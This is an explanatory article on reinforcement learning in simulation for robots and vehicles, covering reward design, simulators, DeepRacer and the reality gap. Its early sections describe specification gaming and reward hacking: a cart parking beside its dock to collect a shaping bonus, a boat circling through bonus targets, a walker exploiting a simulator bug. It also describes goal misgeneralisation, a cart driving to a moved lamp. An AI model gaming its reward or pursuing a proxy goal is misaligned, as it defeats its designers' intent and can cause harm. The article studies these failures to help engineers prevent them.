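# Training robots and vehicles in simulation, and the risk that they learn the wrong objective

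## How a machine is trained in simulation, and how its objective can go wrong

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. Engineers write a rule that scores the machine's behaviour instead of specifying how it should move. They let the machine try things and adjust the controller so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. For robots, road vehicles and drones, much of this trial and error now happens in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine and its surroundings would move. The engineers then copy the finished controller onto the physical machine. The controller may perform badly there because the real world differs from the simulator, or it may handle those differences well but still do something nobody wanted.

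A hypothetical warehouse cart must drive to its charging dock when its battery runs low. Ten times a second, it receives an *observation*, which consists of a camera image, its wheel speeds and distances from a laser scanner. It then carries out an *action*, which sets a speed for each wheel. The *policy* is the function that turns the observation into the action, and is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers called parameters. An observation may be incomplete, as OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* explains. The cart's camera, for example, cannot see behind shelves. After each action, the *reward function* produces a number: 10 if the cart docks, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. The shelving, obstacles and starting point in the simulated warehouse change from run to run, but the dock is always under a bright lamp.

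One run from start to end is a *rollout*. Its *return* is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2014) gives the standard formula. For a run of $T$ steps, with $r_i$ as the reward that follows the $i$-th action, it comes to

$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, docking on the 50th step has a return of $10 \times 0.99^{49} \approx 6.1$, and docking on the 200th step has a return of about 1.4, so the discount alone favours docking sooner.

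Chance enters every run, so training aims at the *expected* return, the average over all the rollouts that a policy might produce. Stanford's *RL Basics* builds up the probability of a rollout $\tau$, a sequence of states $s$ and actions $a$, from the starting state and then, step by step, from the physics and the policy's choices:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho_0(s_1) \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)\, \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

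Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T} \gamma^{i-1} r_i\right].$$

If the policy sees only observations, its input contains those instead of $s_i$. Training changes only the policy, $\pi_\theta$. The other two factors are $\rho_0$, which determines the scenes that runs start from, and $p$, the physics. In a simulator, people wrote both, and both will cause problems for the cart.

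### The training loop

During training, the current policy drives in the simulator, usually in many copies at once. Some random noise is added to its actions so that it tries things it would not otherwise do. The computer records the observations, actions and rewards. An algorithm then shifts the policy's parameters a little in the direction that should raise the expected return, and the process repeats with the updated policy.

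Methods differ mainly in how they find that direction. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual choice in robotics, estimates it from freshly sampled actions and then discards the data. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) uses algorithms that keep old data and learn from it again. *XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) also trains a second network, a world model, to predict the robot's next state, and improves the policy on short rollouts computed inside that model.

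Whatever the method, the policy becomes good at what the records contain. Bohlinger and Peters saw this in a walking humanoid. When every simulated robot acted with exploration noise, the records held no examples of the policy acting without it. After about 45 minutes of training, the policy run without noise, which is how they evaluate it, sank into a crouch and fell in up to 61% of test runs. Letting half the robots act without noise fixed the problem.

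### Why the trial and error happens in a simulator

An untrained policy moves a robot more or less at random, which makes a legged robot fall. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warned that extensive trial and error can damage physical legged robots and make tuning on them prohibitively expensive. They trained a real robot to walk, but with an algorithm they had designed to need few trials. A fall in a simulator does no damage, and the program simply detects that the torso has touched the ground, ends the run and starts another.

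The other reason is speed. A physical robot yields one second of experience per second. Bohlinger and Peters simulate 4,096 humanoids in parallel at 50 control steps a second, so each step of the batch adds about 82 seconds of experience. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already shown that simulating thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs) could cut training to minutes. Seo and colleagues trained humanoid walking policies in 15 minutes on one RTX 4090 graphics card, and ran policies trained with their recipe on two models of real humanoid robot. Bohlinger and Peters then trained a walking policy to its target accuracy in 0.77 minutes on four H100 data-centre GPUs, excluding start-up and compilation, which take between 20 seconds and about 3 minutes. They have so far tested their policies only in simulation.

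Engineers need the speed because they rarely train a policy only once. Seo and colleagues describe the usual cycle: train a policy, put it on the robot, find a mismatch in the dynamics or the sensors, correct the simulator, and train again from the beginning. A fifteen-minute run makes that cycle bearable. Faster training does not improve the reward, though, and a policy can learn a faulty reward just as quickly as a good one.

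### Intention, reward and behaviour

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish three objectives that people easily confuse. The *ideal objective* is the behaviour the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *design objective* is the specification they give the system, which here means the reward function. The *revealed objective* is whatever best describes what the finished system does.

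For the cart, the wish is roughly to reach the charger promptly without hitting anyone, damaging anything or blocking the aisle. The blueprint is 10 points for docking. Real blueprints are longer but still don't fully match the wish. The walking reward of Seo and colleagues has fewer than ten terms, while older designs often had more than twenty. Two of its terms reward the robot for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, and these are mainly responsible for producing a walk. Most of the others discourage unwanted ways of matching the command: crossed feet, a tilted torso, extreme joint angles and jerky actions.

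The cart's network maps images to wheel speeds, and nothing in the training procedure requires it to store a goal. Shah and colleagues therefore define goals by behaviour. They call a policy's behaviour consistent with a goal in a given setting if the policy performs that task well there, without claiming that it has an inner desire. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once. In the simulated warehouse, a cart that always reaches the dock also always reaches the lamp, so its behaviour is consistent with both goals.

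### The same cart, failing in different ways

Suppose the trained cart docks successfully in nearly every simulated run. On its first morning in the real warehouse, the floor is wet from mopping. The cart brakes at the distance that was always enough in simulation, slides past the dock and hits a rack. This is a *capability failure*, meaning that the policy lacks a skill the new conditions require. The simulated floor was always dry, so training never included the longer stopping distances of a wet floor. Engineers can include them by randomly varying the friction during training, which is one form of domain randomisation.

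Now go back to the simulator and change the reward. With points only for docking, an untrained cart almost never earns anything and has little to learn from. An engineer tries to help by adding one point for every step that the cart spends within half a metre of the dock. Practitioners call such an addition a *shaping reward*. In a run with no time limit, a cart that stops beside the dock and stays there collects

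$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100,$$

while a cart that docks at once collects 10 and ends the run. The best policy under this reward parks next to the charger and never plugs in. The docking bonus would have to exceed 100 before docking became the better choice.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One example is a boat in a racing game that circled through the same bonus targets instead of finishing the course, which is the same kind of error as the cart's. Specification gaming is also called *reward hacking*, and Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, traces it to a misspecified reward. The learning algorithm has not malfunctioned. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find a loophole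 that a poorer one misses, so a reward that seemed adequate can fail after the algorithm is upgraded. They also include tricks that exploit simulator bugs, such as a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. It is useful to call these tricks *simulator exploitation*, because fixing them requires changing the simulated physics rather than the reward.

Now suppose the original reward is restored, so that the cart earns 10 points for docking and nothing else. This reward was correct in every training scene. Electricians then move the lamp to the far end of the aisle. The cart leaves its bay, steers around two pallets, waits for a forklift, and stops under the lamp, fifteen metres from the dock. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a machine keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

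The reward alone could not have prevented this. In every training scene, driving to the dock and driving to the lamp required the same actions and earned the same points, so no update favoured one over the other. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give two conditions that must hold for the failure to arise. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and there must be a proxy, which is another goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. Both conditions can hold without the failure occurring, so the cart might still have learned to look for the dock. They expect policies to favour proxies that are easier to learn, and a bright lamp visible above the shelving is plausibly easier than a low metal box.

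Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal definition. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new setting is low and, on average over its rollouts there,

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau).$$

The left side is the probability of the rollout if the behaviour optimises *some* reward function, averaged over a range of candidates. The right side is its probability if the behaviour follows some rule with no such aim. A path that weaves between pallets and stops exactly under a lamp is likely on the first assumption and very unlikely on the second. In a gridworld small enough for the full calculation, the formula gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to one that got stuck. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable for large environments.

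Shah and colleagues add the condition that the policy must be *able* to do the intended task in the new setting. The cart that skidded on the wet floor also earned nothing and followed a path that looked purposeful, so the first definition could include it. The added condition excludes it if it cannot stop on that floor. Ability is a matter of degree, however, and their provisional test is whether a little further tuning would produce the skill.

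Safety researchers pay a lot of attention to goal misgeneralisation, even though in the warehouse the skid does more damage than the wrong parking spot. One reason is that the usual repairs can make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a learned model of its world and a biased estimate of reward. A better world model would reduce the policy's capability failures, but could also make it more effective at reaching the wrong goal. Similarly, better brakes and a better map would help the cart reach the wrong lamp more reliably. Another reason is that the failure is hard to spot from the machine's motion, because a cart that parks under the wrong lamp has still driven perfectly.

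### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, call a gap between that intention and the reward *outer misalignment*, and a gap between the reward and the resulting behaviour *inner misalignment*. On that reading, the cart beside the dock is a case of outer misalignment and the cart under the lamp is a case of inner misalignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), an early source on inner misalignment, covers a narrower case, in which the trained model itself runs an internal search towards an objective. It describes its argument as speculative. Shah and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues do not require such a search, and the cart could drive to the lamp without one.

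People disagree about where to draw the line between outer and inner misalignment. *Outer vs inner misalignment* begins with a simple test, which applies the original reward function to competent but undesirable behaviour in the new setting. The failure is outer if the score is high and inner if it is low. The essay then concedes that the test becomes less clear under large changes, such as the move from simulation to the real world, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward. If the cart's simulator had stored the dock and lamp as a single object, and the reward gave 10 points for reaching "the charging point", nobody would have decided whether a lamp on its own counts.

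*"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* goes further, arguing that if the training process optimises successfully, any failure to generalise from training to deployment is an outer alignment failure. Krakovna and colleagues come close to this view when they include the choice of training environment in the task specification, so that a lamp that never moves is a flaw in the specification.

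*Pop quiz* questions the value of sorting failures into outer and inner. Its author gave more than ten alignment researchers two versions of a story about a code-writing AI. Most called the failure outer in the shorter version, and almost all called it inner in the more detailed one, although the added detail was consistent with the shorter version. The post allows that some cases are easy to sort because a program computes the reward, including the boat and a video-game agent that ran past a relocated coin. The cart is also such a case. For these cases, one practical test the post discusses is whether the feedback on the actual training data was bad. If it was, the reward needs correcting. If it was not, the remedy is to vary the training scenes or change how the policy generalises. A reply under the post gives a good argument for examining the feedback used in training, which is that a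 reward nobody computed during training cannot have shaped the policy.

The table below applies that test to a cart that has failed to charge. The questions can't show whether a cart has failed, because one that docks properly would also get three yeses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a flawed objective and bad generalisation can occur together. A cart trained with the half-metre bonus, for example, might well end up waiting beside the wrong lamp.

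| Failure | Was the reward high in training? | Did the reward agree with the intention there? | Is the behaviour competent in the new setting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability failure: skids on the wet floor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specification gaming: waits beside the dock | Yes | No | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation: drives to the moved lamp | Yes | Yes | Yes, towards the wrong goal |

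## Building the simulator and running the training in the cloud

A system for training in simulation has a physics engine, simulated sensors, a way to run many copies of the scene at once, a learner that updates the policy, and storage for the results. Isaac Lab, an open-source framework from the chip maker NVIDIA, supplies most of these parts and connects to outside libraries for the learner. NVIDIA describes it in *Isaac Lab* (2025).

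### From one control step to thousands of robots

An engineer starts by describing the scene. For the warehouse cart, this means entering the shape and mass of each part, how the wheels attach, the friction between tyres and floor, and the camera's position. The *physics engine* uses the current positions and speeds to work out the forces from motors, gravity and contact, then moves everything forward by one *time step*, a few thousandths of a second. Isaac Lab uses an engine called PhysX.

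An *actuator model* converts each command from the policy into the force that a real motor would deliver, which the physics engine then applies. This conversion is needed because real motors respond late and weaken at high speed. Isaac Lab has models that delay each command by a set number of steps, models that limit the force according to speed, and small neural networks that engineers train on recordings from the hardware.

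The physics usually updates more often than the policy acts. If the policy acts 50 times a second and the physics updates 200 times a second, each action lasts for four physics steps. The program then checks whether the run has ended, computes the reward, resets any finished copies and produces the next observation.

Some observations, such as joint angles and contact forces, come from the physics simulation with little extra computation. Camera images take much more. When Isaac Lab rendered each camera's picture separately, one high-end graphics card ran out of memory above 48 cameras. Its *tiled* camera renders the pictures side by side in one large image, which is slightly less realistic but allows several thousand cameras. For a laser scanner, the program can skip rendering and compute only the distance to the nearest surface along each ray. It measures all those distances at the same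 instant, whereas a real rotating scanner measures them one after another. If the cart turns at 90 degrees a second and its scanner rotates ten times a second, the cart turns nine degrees during each real scan, causing a distortion that the simulated scan lacks.

The engineer builds one scene, and Isaac Lab makes many copies of it on the graphics processor. The states of all the robots are stored in one array with a row per robot, so a single operation can update thousands of them. The learner reads observations and rewards from the same graphics memory, which avoids slow transfers to the main processor. However, PhysX still accepts changes to masses and friction coefficients only through the main processor.

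The learner regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the policy's current parameters. Later checkpoints are not always better, so engineers keep many and compare them. Isaac Lab can also log how much each term of the reward contributed and why each run ended. These records are more useful than the total return, which can rise because one minor term contributes far more than anyone expected. Anyone who wants to repeat or audit the training will also need the reward code, the simulator settings and the software versions.

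*Isaac Lab* reports more than 900,000 control steps a second for a robot hand and arm learning to lift objects, with 16,384 copies running on eight graphics processors. An arm learning to open a drawer exceeded 1.6 million. These are NVIDIA's measurements of its own product, and they include the time spent on learning. Neither task used cameras, and tasks with cameras run more slowly.

A more modest system might manage 100,000 control steps a second in total. At 50 steps per simulated second, that gives

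$$\frac{100{,}000}{50} = 2{,}000$$

simulated seconds every second, or 7.2 million an hour, which is about 83 days. No single robot lives through those 83 days, however. With 4,096 copies, each one gets about 29 minutes of experience per hour of training. Even at 900,000 steps a second, each of the 16,384 copies advances only about 55 steps, which is close to real time for a robot that acts 50 times a second. Parallel simulation therefore gives a policy a great many short experiences. A problem that takes a whole shift to develop, such as a motor slowly overheating, won't appear unless someone starts runs with the motor already hot.

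### Hand-built, learned and reconstructed simulators

PhysX is a hand-built engine, meaning that people wrote its equations. Its main advantage is control. An engineer can change the friction, add a forklift or move the lamp away from the dock, and can create dangerous situations that nobody would want to record. But someone has to model everything that matters, and contact, cloth and fluids are hard to model well.

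Which hand-built simulator to use depends on the task. Gao, Pagnucco and colleagues (2026) compare nine of them in *NVIDIA Isaac Sim*. MuJoCo and PyBullet are light and efficient for learning control but have limited rendering, Gazebo connects well to standard robot software, and CARLA specialises in road traffic. The paper rates Isaac Sim, the platform Isaac Lab is built on, as the most comprehensive, though one of the four authors works for NVIDIA. Isaac Sim's photorealistic images add little for a policy whose only inputs are wheel speeds and distances.

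A learned simulator replaces the equations with a neural network, $f_\phi$, that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to reduce the prediction error over recorded data:

$$\min_\phi \sum_t \left\| f_\phi(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \right\|^2.$$

Such a network can capture effects that nobody knows how to write down, such as the play in a worn gearbox. But it is reliable only near the situations in its data, and its errors accumulate because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If every step enlarges an existing error by 5%, an error of one millimetre grows to 13 centimetres after 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 steps a second. This is a good reason to keep rollouts inside a learned model short, as Bohlinger and Peters do with their humanoid. Another is that a policy may learn to exploit the model's errors. Isaac Lab's neural-network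 actuators are a cautious compromise, in which the network predicts only the motor's response and the simulator's ordinary physics computes the rest.

The third option is to reconstruct a real place from recordings. In *3D Gaussian splatting*, a program represents the place as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered views match the original photographs. It can then render the place from new viewpoints. *Isaac Lab* describes putting simulated robots and objects inside such scenes, where they can cast shadows on the reconstruction. This produces realistic images without artists having to model every object. But the blobs record only appearance, so the shapes that the robot can collide with, and their weight and friction, have to come from another source.

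A reconstruction also preserves coincidences from the day it was recorded. If the lamp hung over the dock that day, it hangs there in every simulated run, however realistic the picture. Someone has to edit the scene so that the lamp and the dock appear separately.

### DeepRacer, from the cloud to a small car

DeepRacer is a small, well-documented example of the whole path from training in the cloud to running on hardware. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, built it as a teaching platform around a 1/18-scale car with one camera. The paper *DeepRacer* (Balaji, Mallya and colleagues, 2019), written entirely by AWS employees, describes the original system and its tests.

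AWS ran the simulation and the learning on separate machines. The simulation workers used AWS's RoboMaker service to run the Gazebo simulator with a model of the car and a track. Each worker fetched the latest policy from storage, used it to drive the simulated car, and wrote the observations, actions and rewards to a shared database. A trainer on SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, read these records, updated the policy by PPO after every 20 runs, and saved each new version to storage. A separate simulation tested the saved versions. Adding workers sped up training, but 16 were only slightly faster than 8.

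The policy receives a greyscale image of 160 by 120 pixels and picks one of ten actions, each a combination of steering angle and throttle. The default reward favours staying near the centre line. AWS measured the physical car's dimensions, speeds and steering angles and entered them in the simulator, then matched the simulated camera's height, angle and field of view to real pictures. The simulated and physical cars also both take about ten actions a second, according to AWS's *Simulated-to-real performance gaps*.

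After training, the user loads the policy onto the car over Wi-Fi, and the car's software converts it to a format that runs quickly on the small onboard processor. The car then computes its steering from its own camera, without using the cloud. It does not learn as it drives because, AWS explains, the necessary feedback exists only in the simulator. The reward depends on quantities such as the distance from the track's centre, which AWS's *Create a model* lists among the inputs that the simulator supplies. Without a reward signal on the physical track, people have to judge the driving there by other means.

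Balaji and colleagues tested each policy on physical tracks in 30 trials, six in each of five conditions: low speed, higher speed, bright sunlight, no barriers around the track, and a track made of tape in an office corridor. Their best policy succeeded in 27 trials and lapped a replica of a simulated track in 11 seconds, at 1.6 metres a second. Small changes in training could make a large difference. One policy succeeded in 13 trials, while another, trained on the same pair of tracks but with randomly varied image colours, succeeded in 26.

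They also report that policies which did consistently well in a varied simulated test tended to do well on the real track, but their figures show that this was not always so. A policy with a top training speed of 0.33 metres a second completed the whole track in simulation but succeeded in only 4 of the 30 physical trials. One with a top training speed of 2.33 metres a second completed an average of 58% of the simulated track and succeeded in 24. The simulated scores are not strictly comparable, since the faster policy presumably faced a harder test, but anyone choosing between the two by score alone would have picked the one that did worse on the real track.

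Koparan and Javadi (2024), in *DeepRacer on Physical Track*, found a larger gap. They used AWS's standard centre-line reward, trained twelve policies with different settings, and counted how often the car left the track. The six policies trained for one hour left it 26 times in 18 simulated laps (1.4 times a lap) and 233 times in 48 physical laps (4.9 times a lap). The other six, trained for two hours, left it 17 times in simulation and 213 times on the physical track. The longer training cut the number of times the car left the track by about a third in simulation but by only 9% on the physical track. Among the one-hour policies, the two that left the track the fewest times in simulation came fourth and last on the physical track.

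The same researchers trained a policy to avoid two boxes, using stereo cameras and a laser scanner. After extra training, it completed three simulated laps without a collision, but on the physical track it hit a box in eight of ten approaches. They did not establish the cause, and suggest examining the size of the boxes and how the scanner works. Some of the trouble in the laps without boxes may have been mechanical. *DeepRacer*'s simulated car steers precisely, but a racer's guide, *deepracer how to master physical racing*, describes physical cars that pull to one side when the policy tells them to go straight, and that roll if they corner too fast.

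AWS has discontinued RoboMaker, as Crowe (2025) reported in *AWS RoboMaker shuts down after failing to gain traction*. DeepRacer has been unavailable in the AWS console since 15 December 2025, and AWS no longer sells the cars on amazon.com. Customers can instead run an open-source version of DeepRacer in their own AWS accounts. AWS's *Overview* (2026) confirms that users can still download a trained policy to a car. AWS says that in the new system each training request joins a queue, a SageMaker job trains and evaluates the policy, and a storage bucket holds the policy and results. AWS's examples price the computing at $0.714 an hour, so a 90-minute training run costs about $1.07 before storage and other charges.

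### Checks to run before training

Engineers can find some mismatches before they train anything. This is worth doing because they may have to retrain a policy from scratch if it learned on faulty physics.

One check is to replay recorded commands. An engineer drives the physical cart, logs the commands and the resulting motion, and then sends the same commands to the simulated cart from the same starting position. Suppose the cart brakes from 1.5 metres a second on a floor with a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.6. The expected stopping distance is

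$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} = \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 0.6 \times 9.81} \approx 0.19 \text{ metres}.$$

If the physical cart takes 0.30 metres to stop, either the floor is more slippery than in the simulator or the brakes act about 70 milliseconds late. It should be possible to tell which from the log of wheel speeds. Adjusting the simulator to match such measurements is called system identification. The check covers only the recorded conditions, so even a perfect match on a dry floor doesn't establish that the simulator is accurate on a wet one, where a friction coefficient of 0.2 would increase the stopping distance to 0.57 metres. For a legged robot, the comparison should use short stretches of motion, because a tiny difference can determine whether the robot falls.

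Engineers should also look for impossible forces and energies. When a 40-kilogram cart stands still on a level floor, the upward forces on its wheels should add up to about 392 newtons. If they jitter, or if the wheels sink into the floor, the contact settings need work. In a closed mechanical system, the total energy $E$, which includes motion, height and any compressed springs, can rise by no more than the work that the motors put in:

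$$E(t_2) - E(t_1) \le \int_{t_1}^{t_2} \sum_j \tau_j\, \omega_j \, dt,$$

where $\tau_j$ is the torque of motor $j$ and $\omega_j$ is its speed. This test should include random and extreme commands, since an untrained policy will produce plenty of them. If the simulator creates energy from nothing, training may find a way to earn reward with it.

The time step can be the source of that energy. Consider a frictionless spring that oscillates at $\omega$ radians a second. The simplest update rule, called explicit Euler, uses the old position and speed to compute the new ones. It multiplies the spring's energy at every step of length $\Delta t$ by

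$$1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2.$$

With $\omega = 20$ and a step of 5 milliseconds, each step multiplies the spring's energy by 1.01, so after the 200 steps in one simulated second the spring has more than seven times its original energy. With a step of 1 millisecond, it still gains about 49% in one simulated second. Robotics engines use better rules than this, but stiff joints and hard contacts can still make them unstable.

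Engineers can check whether the time step is short enough by halving it and repeating the same commands, with the policy's rate unchanged. If the cart's stopping distance changes noticeably, part of the original figure came from numerical error rather than the modelled floor. Halving the step roughly doubles the physics computation, so engineers usually look for the longest step at which the results stay steady.

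### How accurate does a simulator have to be?

Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on feedback and control, writes in *Reticulating Splines* that no one knows how detailed a simulator must be. Many engineers expect a simple model to be enough if the machine can react quickly and strongly to its errors, but nobody can say in general how quickly or strongly it must react. More detail does not always help. Recht cites a paper on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car's motion did as well as a more accurate one that included forces.

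Recht also gives the counterargument that two systems can respond almost identically to a fixed series of commands and still behave completely differently once a controller reacts to their output. A simulator could therefore pass a replay test despite being wrong in a way that matters. In his words, a model has to be "perfect in exactly the right places", and engineers usually can't know those places in advance.

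The robot results fit the view that how accurate a simulator must be depends on how close the machine runs to its limits. At half a metre a second, even a DeepRacer policy with less than five minutes of training and no randomisation got round the physical track. At higher speeds, results were much more sensitive to the training. *Isaac Lab* describes a policy for Spot, a four-legged robot, that ran on hardware without further training at up to 5.2 metres a second, nearly three times the robot's default limit. The engineers had closely modelled the delays and torque limits of its motors. This level of detail was enough, but the result doesn't show that a cruder model would have failed.

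It makes sense, then, to focus on simulating whatever limits the task. For the cart, that means modeling braking, wheel grip and sensor delay before the exact reflections on the shelving, unless the camera policy depends on those reflections. Recht, with some irony, expects teams to find what they missed through the usual cycle of deploying, correcting the simulator and retraining.

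## Closing the gap between simulator and machine

The *reality gap* is the set of differences between a simulator and the physical world that change how a policy performs. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish it from the *performance gap*, which is how far one policy's results differ between the two:

$$G(\pi) = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|.$$

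Here $J$ is the policy's expected return in each setting. A simulator can be wrong about many things without creating a performance gap, as long as the policy doesn't depend on them. But a small gap doesn't mean the policy works. For example, a cart that never reaches its dock in either simulation or the warehouse has a gap of zero.

### What differs, and how it shows on the hardware

Some differences are in the dynamics, meaning how the machine and its surroundings move. Most simulators treat a robot's parts as perfectly rigid, while real frames bend and vibrate under load. Simulators also simplify contact, so an object that stayed in the gripper in simulation may slip out of the real one. If the simulated mass or friction is wrong, the machine tends to overshoot or stop short. Aljalbout and colleagues also point to the battery, which few simulators model. Its voltage drops under load and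 with age, and the motors then deliver less torque than the policy was trained with. The loss matters most during fast movements, when the robot is already close to its limits.

Actuators also add errors. The policy's commands reach the motor through layers of electronics and firmware, which are often proprietary. These layers may filter commands, cap the current or limit how fast a command can change. Gears also have some play. As a result, movements can be late or jerky, and very small ones may disappear or turn into jitter.

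Sensors are hard to imitate because real noise has structure. Many simulators add random errors of a fixed size to each reading, but a real depth camera loses whole patches at the edges of objects, and its errors grow with distance. A motion sensor drifts slowly in one direction. A policy can average out independent errors but not drift. A robot trained with the simpler noise may fail to recognise an object or lose track of where it is when it runs on hardware.

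Delay can make a good controller unstable. Suppose the cart corrects its heading at a rate of $k$ times its heading error $e$, using a measurement that is $D$ seconds old:

$$\frac{de(t)}{dt} = -k\, e(t-D).$$

Without delay, the error dies away smoothly for any positive $k$. With a delay of $D$ seconds, the cart starts to weave once $kD$ exceeds about 0.37, and its swings grow once it exceeds about 1.57. If $k$ is 8 per second, a delay of 50 milliseconds causes slight weaving, and a delay of 200 milliseconds makes the swings grow. A simulator without delay would not penalize the policy for correcting this strongly.

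Physical robots also have safety software that the simulator may lack, such as a virtual wall that stops an arm or a routine that halts the robot when its radio link fails. A policy trained without these interventions may react badly to them.

### Measuring the machine

System identification extends the replay check by having engineers adjust the simulator's parameters until the replayed commands produce the recorded motion. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues did this for the motors of a two-legged robot called Mini π in *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025).

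They removed one motor, fixed it to a table and attached a rod of known mass. They then drove it with random mixtures of slow and fast swings and recorded its angle and speed. They kept the motor's position control weak so that its own friction would show up in the data. In the simulator, they fitted three parameters $z$: the rotor's inertia, a constant friction, and a damping force that grows with speed. The fit minimises

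$$\sum_{j} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| s'_{i,j}(z) - s_{i,j} \right\|^2,$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is the recorded state at step $i$ of segment $j$ and $s'_{i,j}(z)$ is the simulated one. Each segment lasts only four steps of a millisecond and starts from a recorded state, so simulation errors have little time to build up. The simulator is *differentiable*, which means it can compute how a small change in each parameter would change the error. The search can therefore move directly towards a better fit.

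On commands held back from the fit, the fitted model's squared error was about one eighth that of a baseline model without friction or damping. The researchers then trained a walking policy on each model and ran both policies on the physical robot with no further training, which roboticists call *zero-shot transfer*. The robot walked ten times with each policy, for seven seconds each time. With the policy from the fitted model, it covered an average of 1.64 metres in the commanded direction and turned 27 degrees off course, compared with 1.12 metres and 109 degrees with the baseline policy.

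That is a large improvement over a weak baseline. Neither policy used domain randomisation, so the experiment shows that measuring a motor's friction is better than ignoring it, but doesn't compare measuring with randomising. Even the better policy drifted noticeably. Kovalev and colleagues also had to halve the scale of the turning-rate signal on the real robot because its sensor was inaccurate, a problem that measuring the motors could not fix.

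Identification can only fit parameters that the simulator has. If the real motor responds late and the model has no delay, the fit may raise the friction to compensate, and the result will be wrong for other movements. One remedy is to train a neural network on the remaining difference between simulated and recorded motion. Aljalbout and colleagues cite fast drones, where a network supplied aerodynamic forces missing from the standard equations. Kovalev and colleagues first tried modeling the whole motor with a network, but its predictions were erratic where data was sparse, and collecting more data risked damaging the motor.

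### Training over a range of conditions

Domain randomisation accepts that some of the settings are unknown. Engineers list the uncertain parameters, give each a range, and draw new values at the start of every simulated run. Training then looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ that do best on average:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[ J(\theta, \xi) \right],$$

where $\xi$ is one complete set of simulator settings, $P$ is the distribution they come from, and $J(\theta, \xi)$ is the policy's expected return under those settings. In *plain* randomisation, the policy never learns which settings it has been given.

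Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, trained a robot arm this way to push a box across a table. They varied the box's mass between 0.1 and 1 kilogram, its friction with the table between 0.2 and 0.8, and the duration of each action between 40 and 60 milliseconds. They also added a few millimetres of random error to the box's reported position.

The choice of range matters a great deal, as the warehouse cart can illustrate. Its simulator assumed a friction coefficient of 0.6, but the physical cart needed 0.30 metres to stop instead of 0.19. Suppose the wheel-speed log shows that the floor is responsible, which puts the real coefficient near 0.4. The cart has to drive down a 60-metre aisle where pallets sometimes stick out, and it first sees each pallet from half a metre away. If the brakes act at once, the highest speed from which it can stop within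 a distance $d$ is

$$v = \sqrt{2 \mu g d}.$$

If a policy has learned to avoid every collision in training but cannot detect how slippery the floor is, it must drive slowly enough for the most slippery floor it trained on.

| Friction range in training | Speed | Time for the aisle | Stopping distance on the real floor (0.4) | Stopping distance after mopping (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow guess, 0.55 to 0.65 | 2.32 m/s | 26 s | 0.69 m, hits the pallet | 1.38 m, hits the pallet |
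| Wide guess, 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.40 m/s | 43 s | 0.25 m | 0.50 m, only just stops |
| Measured, 0.35 to 0.45 | 1.85 m/s | 32 s | 0.44 m | 0.88 m, hits the pallet |

With the narrow guess, the cart is fastest but collides at about 1.2 metres a second. The wide guess is safe on both floors but adds about 17 seconds to every trip. Measuring the real floor with some test stops recovers most of that time, but the result holds only while the floor stays dry. The engineers would also have to measure the mopped floor or keep the cart off it until it dries.

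Even the wide range doesn't guarantee a safe cart, because the formula maximises average reward. At 1.5 metres a second, the cart would fail to stop only where the coefficient is below 0.23, which is about 5% of the floors drawn evenly from the wide range. If the faster trips add more reward than those collisions take away, training will favour the higher speed. Adversarial training addresses this with a second agent that learns to apply the most damaging disturbances. No range of friction values would help a cart that has learned to drive to the lamp instead of the dock.

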